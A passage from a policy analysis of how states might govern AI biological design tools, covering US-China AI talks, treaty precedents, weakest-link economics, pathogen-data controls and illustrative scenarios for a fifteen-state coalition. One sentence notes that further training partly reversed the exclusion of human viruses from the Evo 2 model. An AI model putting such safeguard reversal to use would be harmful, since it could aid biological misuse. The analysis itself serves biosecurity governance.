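Countries that might lead a campaign are easier to find. Littlewood and Lentzos describe new groups in the Convention's talks that cut across the old political blocs. For instance, Denmark, Malawi, Montenegro, Norway, Panama, Singapore and Uruguay wrote a joint paper on verification. Norway began the process that led to the cluster munitions ban, and Panama helped propose negotiations on autonomous weapons. These seven countries have worked together before, though their paper was about verifying the Convention in general.

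### The case that only the major powers matter

James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI are premature. Writing for the center after news of the AI-designed phages, he argues that governments reach serious agreements only when they fear the same thing. American and Soviet leaders shared such a fear because they remembered the Second World War, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown them how easily another world war could start. He sees no comparable fear of AI among today's leaders.

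Any agreement would need personal support from the leaders of the major nuclear powers, and Lewis thinks an agreement without China would have limited value. He would not start at the UN, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. He also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He says that in earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

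Lewis can imagine two kinds of agreement. In the first, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents would promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but he considers this unlikely while China and Russia are preoccupied and the Trump administration prefers to discuss trade. In the second, governments would agree on performance thresholds, as one supplier group does for missiles by specifying payload and range. He doesn't think anyone understands AI well enough yet to choose thresholds that would last. The American reporting threshold of 2023 soon became outdated, which supports his view.

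He also doubts that AI has changed the main reason governments avoid biological weapons, which is that the weapons are unpredictable and can infect the attacker's own side. This is reassuring about most states, but some of the individuals and terrorist groups that worry the London signatories might not care whom a disease infected.

The campaigners reply that major powers don't have to take part. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the landmine and nuclear weapons bans as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding treaties when the largest military powers refuse to join. It also notes that governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, despite their mutual distrust.

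These examples show that a coalition can conclude a treaty, but they don't address Lewis's point about its value, which is stronger for design tools than for mines. A mine that Belgium destroys can no longer hurt anyone, whatever Russia does. But even if every coalition member stopped its developers from publishing a hazardous model, one release in a country outside the coalition could still make the same capability available everywhere. Since most known models come from the United States and China, Lewis is largely right about the release of weights.

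He is less persuasive about a coalition's other options. Its members could screen DNA orders, protect hazardous data from their own laboratories and check who uses their own restricted models. Each of these measures would reduce the danger somewhat even if China and the United States did nothing. A coalition could also write and test rules before the major powers were ready for them. If leaders will act only after a shared scare, a text drafted in advance would help, because governments would then have little time to write a good one.

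Lewis prefers to amend existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so it could leave out the same countries as a coalition treaty.

A coalition could also make negotiations under the Convention harder. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, China, Iran and Russia consider mechanisms outside the Convention irrelevant to strengthening it. These states might use a rival treaty as an excuse to concede even less in Geneva. Think Global Health expects small groups to complement the Convention, as supplier groups and others have done with older treaties. A coalition is more likely to do so if it sticks to practical measures such as screening and does not claim to interpret the Convention for everyone.

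### What civil society would contribute

Lewis wants to keep private participants at a distance. He thinks non-governmental participation could turn negotiations into seminars, and he warns against a Davos-style format with well-meaning business leaders "participating as equals with states".

Experts on AI and biology already meet often. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 of them met at Asilomar in California in April 2026, the same month as the London meeting, to discuss nuclear and biological risks. Many of the same people and organisations appear on one statement after another, but no government has yet accepted an obligation as a result.

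But Lewis objects to giving outsiders equal status, and the earlier coalitions did not do that. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions supplied evidence and publicised governments' positions, while governments adopted the treaty texts. Officials negotiating about design tools would depend on outsiders even more. They would need developers to explain what a model can do and DNA suppliers to explain what they can detect, much as diplomats needed chemical companies to help design inspections.

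A bigger problem is that few members of civil society in this field speak for the public. Landmine campaigners included survivors and the doctors who treated them. In AI and biology, the participants are mostly researchers, companies and the foundations that fund them, and some would have to follow the rules they helped to write. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security both signed the red-lines call. Their knowledge is useful, but governments would also need to hear from patients, and from scientists in countries that would have to ask for access to other people's models.

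### Whether the American–Chinese dialogue covers biology

The United States and China have since begun the kind of talks Lewis considers essential. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an official dialogue on AI. Before the meeting, analysts had named AI-designed biological weapons as one of the two leaders' shared concerns, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

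Both governments announced the dialogue after a second summit in Washington that September, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. Both said it would cover risks and benefits, and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither quoted passage mentions biology.

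Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, ahead of a third summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. His reported remarks do not mention biology, so there is no public evidence that the dialogue formally covers it, although the term "risks" is broad enough for either government to raise it.

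The incident channel might cover biology indirectly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said incidents could include deliberate attacks using AI as well as research accidents. A biological attack would fit that description, but the examples she and other specialists gave concerned computer networks, hospitals and nuclear command systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

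That threshold would be especially hard to set for biology. A cyberattack can be obvious within hours, whereas doctors might take weeks to recognise an unusual outbreak and might never learn whether anyone had used AI. It would be more useful to report earlier signs, such as the theft of a restricted model's weights or an attempt to order dangerous DNA from several suppliers. The two governments would have to trust each other with sensitive information about their companies.

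Unofficial talks between Chinese and American specialists have gone further. They led the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and NTI to publish the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, technical safeguards for AI in biology, and international frameworks to guard against mirror life. Like the London signatories, the two organisations focus on non-state actors, so the Chinese and American governments could take up this agenda without discussing their own biodefence programmes.

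The two governments may not want to add biology to their talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to as much as relations between the two countries allow. The easiest way to add biology would be to include it in the exchange on testing that Bessent described. Even then, the talks would probably focus on the large general-purpose models that both governments are competing over, and leave out the university laboratories that build most design tools.

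## Which features of the precedents carry over

Governments that don't want to wait for the United States and China could write their own agreement on biological design tools. They could draw on earlier treaties and the Australia Group, whose provisions cover almost every question a drafter would face. But negotiators wrote most of those provisions for things that people can count, weigh or destroy.

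The table compares these provisions. The column on treaties made outside consensus covers landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons.

| Feature | Biological Weapons Convention | Treaties made outside consensus | Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia Group | Autonomous weapons talks | Does it carry over to design tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Agents with no peaceful justification (purpose) | Mostly weapons defined by how they work (object); the cluster ban began from their effects | Chemicals meant for hostile use (purpose), with lists for inspectors | Nothing outright; listed goods need a licence (object) | Not settled; the draft defines weapons by function | Purpose carries over; lists do so with changes, for data and not for models |
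| Who must join | Open to all | Any willing state | Open to all | Suppliers that the members accept | CCW members that accept a protocol | Fails for limits on weights unless the main developer countries join |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Votes, at a conference or in the UN | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Consensus, but each member can act alone | Consensus | Two-thirds voting carries over |
| Exemptions | Peaceful and protective work | Training stocks; some advanced munitions | Industry, medicine, research, protection, policing | Published information | Most proposals would regulate some systems, not ban them | Peaceful work carries over with changes; published information fails |
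| Benefits for members | Scientific exchange | Help for victims and with clearance | Easier trade in listed chemicals | Easier trade with other members | Not settled | Carry over with changes: access needs a guarantee |
| Verification | No inspectors | Reports; expert missions for landmines | Declarations and inspections | National licensing only | Not settled | Records and visits carry over with changes; stock accounting fails |
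| Updating | Agreed readings of the text | Mostly fixed definitions | Lists, in about a year | Lists, at meetings or by silence | Not settled | Carries over with changes: much faster |
| Entry into force | Three years after signing began | 30 to 50 ratifications, no named states | Four years after signing began | No treaty; national law | Not settled | Carries over with changes: in two stages |

### Prohibitions, voting and inspection

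A ban on hostile purposes carries over unchanged, but it needs more specific rules alongside it because purpose is hard to observe.

Lists of forbidden models would go out of date too quickly. Lists of data types are more promising, because a laboratory's measurement of what a virus does stays the same once it has been made. A rule based on effects would depend on model tests. These tests could inform a decision about one release, but they are too uncertain to define an international crime.

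The exemption for peaceful work needs to include a check on who the users are. The Australia Group's exemption for published information should not carry over, because it would exempt openly released tools from control.

The rule that members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by a two-thirds vote carries over because it doesn't depend on which weapon a treaty covers. A coalition should write this rule into its founding text, because if it starts out deciding only by consensus, any member could block the rule's adoption later.

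*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, concludes that such agreements must adapt as technology changes. The chemical treaty's procedure for amending its lists is a good model, but it can take a year, and a laboratory could put a hazardous dataset online in that time. An agreement on data would need provisional listings that take effect within weeks and lapse unless members confirm them.

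Stock accounting does not work for files that anyone can copy. Inspections of private developers and DNA suppliers could still show whether an organisation followed its own procedures, but they could not rule out secret copies of a model.

Who must join, what members gain and when the rules should start all depend on how much damage one outsider can do.

### How one release can undo everyone else's restraint

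Each army that complies with a landmine ban reduces the number of mines laid, even if other armies don't comply. If thirty armies each lay 1,000 mines a year and fifteen of them stop, those fifteen lay 15,000 fewer mines a year.

Economists would call the resulting safety a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's safety doesn't use up anyone else's. They usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. As Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explains, the amount sometimes equals the largest single contribution (best-shot) and sometimes the smallest (weakest-link). The usual example of a weakest-link good is a dyke, which floods at its lowest stretch. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes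 the rule as:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what everyone gets. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, by the economist Scott Barrett in Resources, applies the same distinction to countries. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Slowing climate change depends on the total of all countries' efforts. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the disease would have survived if health workers had failed to contain the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977.

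Restraint over open weights follows the smallpox pattern, in which success depends on every country. If no developer in twenty-nine of thirty countries publishes a model with a particular hazardous capability, but one developer in the thirtieth does, the result is the same as if no country had held back.

Real governments can only make a release less likely, so probabilities give a more realistic picture. Suppose thirty countries could each produce such a model, and that developers in each would publish one every ten years on average, independently of the others. These numbers are invented to show the pattern. If n countries remain unrestrained, then:

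chance of at least one release within a year = 1 − e^(−0.1 × n)

With all thirty countries unrestrained, the chance of at least one release is 95%. A ban that works perfectly in the countries that adopt it lowers this only to 78% if fifteen join, and to 26% if twenty-seven do. The expected number of releases halves when half the countries join, as the number of mines does. But most of the harm comes from the first release, because later copies of the same capability add little.

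Economic theory is more encouraging about weakest-link goods than this suggests. Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to public goods in general, but the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule because nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed this in experiments with volunteers, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

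However, the encouraging result depends on participants wanting roughly the same thing. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, model countries that first decide whether to join an agreement and then how much to contribute. Each country's payoff is:

Vᵢ = Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ)

Each country's benefit depends on the lowest contribution by any country, including those outside the agreement, while its cost depends on its own contribution. Identical countries choose the same level and need no treaty. If countries differ, the least interested one sets the level, and the others would waste effort by exceeding it. An agreement among unequal countries fails unless the more interested ones compensate the reluctant ones. With well-designed payments, even an agreement that includes every country can be stable, meaning that no member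 would gain by leaving.

For design tools, the reluctant country might have a growing biotechnology industry and little fear of misuse. Other countries could offer it money, computing power or access to their data. Benefits for members matter more here than in a landmine treaty, which still does some good if a reluctant country stays out. But the model makes bargaining look easier than it is, because it assumes that governments can transfer benefits without waste and that members act together to maximise their joint payoff.

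Restraint over models also lacks the end point that smallpox eradication had, which makes the task harder. Countries could stop vaccinating and save the money once the disease was gone, but governments would have to maintain restraint while the cost of building the models fell. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* discusses agreements on what states should not do and weakest links in separate chapters.

The argument also bears on when an agreement should take effect. Rules on data, assessments and DNA screening do some good even with few members, so they could start after a handful of ratifications. An outright ban on publishing a class of models should wait until the countries able to build them have joined. Requiring particular countries to ratify gives each of them power over the rest. Barrett points out in *Global public goods cross cutting issues* that Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol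 on climate change became essential when the United States declined to ratify. Separate start dates would limit that power to the ban.

### If few developers or little data stand behind the best models

The minimum in Hirshleifer's formula covers only countries that could produce the model. If only three of the thirty countries in the example could, those three governments would control the outcome, and the other twenty-seven could stay out without doing harm.

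The largest biological models may be similarly concentrated, but the field as a whole is not. Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many biological AI tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, according to the 2025 index of these tools. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely for the index, 82.5% had at least one open component. Anyone who can train an open model further could also undermine restrictions without having to build a model from scratch. Concentration reduces the number of countries that must join, but a coalition without the United States and China would still have little control over releases.

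Restricting scarce data is a better solution. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) grades biological data on five levels and gives examples for each. The level just above unrestricted covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The highest level covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms. Above the lower levels, the most important data are costly measurements of what viruses do. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

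If a model needs those measurements to become dangerous, publishing its weights does not undo everyone's restraint, because the model would lack the capability and its users would lack the data to add it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could therefore make open release easier to accept.

They also acknowledge that the framework will need revision if large models can learn enough from genetic sequences, which are mostly public already. Some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, one of the paper's authors, as saying that developers still have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks.

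Even if measurements prove essential, a leaked dataset is as hard to recall as a leaked model. Any virology laboratory that leaks its data could therefore undermine data controls, although these laboratories are easier to regulate than everyone with a computer. Bloomfield and colleagues think the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules.

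### If delay alone is worth having

A coalition that can't prevent a release might still postpone it. In the example of thirty countries, the average wait for the first release, in years, is:

expected wait = 1 / (0.1 × n)

If all thirty countries are unrestrained, the wait is four months. It rises to eight months if fifteen join and to three years and four months if twenty-seven join. The first country to join adds about four days to the wait, and the twenty-ninth adds five years.

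If delay has value, the weakest-link argument is too strong, because every country that joins adds some delay. Economists call such goods "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that countries can form self-enforcing arrangements for these goods and do better than they would without an arrangement. But most of the benefit comes from the last few countries to join, which are likely to be the most reluctant.

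Whether the extra time is useful depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the withholding of an AI model from attackers and defenders, who may each find a substitute. An actor finds one at an average rate of λ times a year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model helps those who would otherwise have gone without. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability after a year as to defenders', assuming the model is equally useful to both. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding mainly delays defenders.

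This is a serious objection to restrictions on biology. A state weapons programme might steal a model or build its own, while a small vaccine laboratory would simply go without. Giving vetted defenders access from the start answers much of it, but only if they can use the time. Commey calculates the chance that defenders will finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute or a planned public release takes place. If the release is τ years away and defenders deploy at a rate of μ, the chance is:

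μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With fast defenders (μ = 2.5), fairly slow attackers (λ = 0.95) and a one-year wait, the chance that defenders finish first during the wait is 70%. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), it is 11%, and even an unlimited wait would barely raise it. Commey chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for biology. Vaccine makers have to test and manufacture a product, so they will usually be slower than a team repairing software. A few months' delay might be enough to improve DNA screening but would do little for vaccines.

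Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under controlled access was best in 18% of them, and publishing its weights with removable safeguards was best in 44%. These shares are not probabilities, and changing only the width of the assumed ranges moved the share for controlled access between 8% and 32%. Controlled access did best where misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes. Those conditions are probably more typical of models that can design dangerous human viruses than of most biological tools, which is a reason to keep the restricted class small.

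### An illustrative agreement among fifteen states

The following agreement is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its deadlines are examples. Suppose fifteen countries with good biology laboratories, not including the United States or China, agree on these rules:

- **Data:** Members control new measurements of what makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment. Everything already public stays public.
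- **Release:** Before publishing the weights of a model trained on data about viruses that infect people, a developer needs an assessment from a national office, which has 30 days to decide. The developer can appeal to an independent panel that all members share.
- **Access:** Vetted researchers in any member state can use controlled data and restricted models on the same terms as scientists in the host country.
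- **Membership:** Any country that passes the necessary laws can join with a full vote, and no existing member can veto it.
- **Decisions:** Members seek consensus and then decide by a two-thirds vote.

The data rule roughly matches the top two of Bloomfield and colleagues' five levels. Scientists would work with the data covered by the rule in a secure research environment, where they could run their own software but take out only checked results. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records. Training a large AI model in such an environment would need far more computing power than small laboratories could pay for, so the fifteen governments would have to fund a shared platform.

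The deadline and appeal respond to a problem that Bloomfield and colleagues describe in American research. Committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the rules to cover private laboratories. They want an independent body to enforce the rules, because an agency that funds research may judge its risks too leniently.

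### A university wants to publish a vaccine model

A university team in a member state has trained a model to predict which version of a viral protein would make the best vaccine. The team wants to publish the weights so that laboratories everywhere can use them.

The national office first looks at the training data. If the team used only public sequences and measurements of protein stability, a short set of tests should be enough. Assessors would test the model as it stands and again after training it further, because researchers have already used further training to partly reverse the exclusion of human viruses from Evo 2. If the model shows no worrying ability, the team publishes it within the month.

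The outcome is different if the team used controlled data on immune evasion, which could help a vaccine designer anticipate new variants or help someone else create one. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data in the secure environment. The university could publish its paper and a version of the model trained without the controlled data, and keep the full model on the shared server for vetted users in all fifteen countries.

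Under this solution, a scientist in a non-member country gets the weaker version, even though that country may need the vaccine most. Opening the server to everyone would be fairer but would remove one of the main reasons to join. Members could reasonably admit outside scientists during outbreaks and reserve routine access for countries that accept the rules.

Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly saves lives. But once the data are public, nobody can restrict them again when the outbreak ends. Giving health agencies and vaccine makers faster access to the server instead would keep some control, but it could leave out a useful laboratory that nobody had thought to include.

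The drafters also have to decide what happens if the national office misses its deadline. Automatic refusal would punish the university for the government's delay, while automatic approval could lead to an irreversible mistake just because the office was understaffed. It would be better to pass the case to the shared panel, which would have its own short deadline.

### A non-member releases a comparable model

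Six months later, a company in a non-member country publishes a model that seems to do everything the university's restricted model can. By the weakest-link argument, the fifteen members have lost control of that capability. Their developers will ask why they should keep following the restrictions.

Members should first check whether the two models are comparable. Commey points out that a model can replace another for one task but not the next. The shared panel could test the foreign model on the abilities that led to the refusal. If it performs much worse on those, the restriction still serves a purpose and should stay.

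If it performs as well, keeping the restriction is hard to defend. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Publishing is then the better choice if:

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

The left side adds the yearly benefits to ordinary users (Δb) and to defenders (Δh) and subtracts any extra misuse by less capable people (Δm). The right side multiplies the one-time loss from an irreversible release (ΔI) by the discount rate (ρ). Once anyone can download the foreign model, including less capable people, publishing the university's version adds little misuse or irreversible loss. Refusing to publish it would mostly hurt the university and the laboratories that wanted its model.

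The agreement should therefore let members lift a restriction once a comparable model is public. A government that wants to help its own industry could call almost any foreign model comparable, but letting the panel decide which models are comparable reduces that risk.

The data rule would still limit outsiders after the release. They could train the foreign model further on public data, but not on the fifteen countries' unpublished measurements. Members could also pass the panel's results to DNA suppliers, which would then know what kinds of design to expect.

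The fifteen could also invite the non-member to join on equal terms, with a vote and the same access as the founders. Unlike an applicant to the Australia Group, it would not need the approval of every existing member. This offer might persuade a country with a few good laboratories. It would appeal much less to the United States or China, which produce plenty of their own data, and either could keep releasing models that force the fifteen to lift their restrictions.

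### A member is suspected of cheating

Suppose a defence laboratory in a member state demonstrates a model that predicts immune evasion far better than other public models. Two other members suspect that the laboratory trained the model on controlled data outside the secure environment, possibly for a weapons programme.

The accusing governments could not prove this from the model's performance alone. The model might have learned more from public sequences than anyone expected, which Bloomfield and colleagues accept is possible.

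They could begin by asking for an explanation within 28 days, as members of the Mine Ban Treaty can. Meanwhile, the shared platform's staff would check who had used the relevant data and whether anyone had copied an unusual amount. Data providers might also have placed hidden identifiers in the files, which could help trace a leak. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that such marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that they must be hard to forge, or a hostile government could use them to frame a member.

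If the explanation was unsatisfactory, a majority could send experts to the laboratory. They would interview staff and compare the laboratory's training records with the model. They might find that a scientist had broken the rules to save time, which would call for a national penalty and better staff training. They might also find a missing log or a dataset that the laboratory could not explain, but they could not rule out a second copy of the model in another building.

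A government determined to cheat would also produce measurements in secret and keep them off the platform. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, and *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that defectors exposed it. The fifteen should protect people who report violations, for example by offering them a safe place to live, because an insider may be the only person who can reveal a secret programme.

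If the evidence was strong, members could vote by a two-thirds majority to suspend the country's access and voting rights until it let inspectors resolve the case. They would not have to ask the UN Security Council. Suspension would also cut off the country's vaccine scientists, who may have done nothing wrong, so the panel should be able to let individual projects continue under supervision. It would hurt a small country that depends on the shared data much more than a country with large laboratories of its own, even though the latter is better able to run a secret weapons programme.
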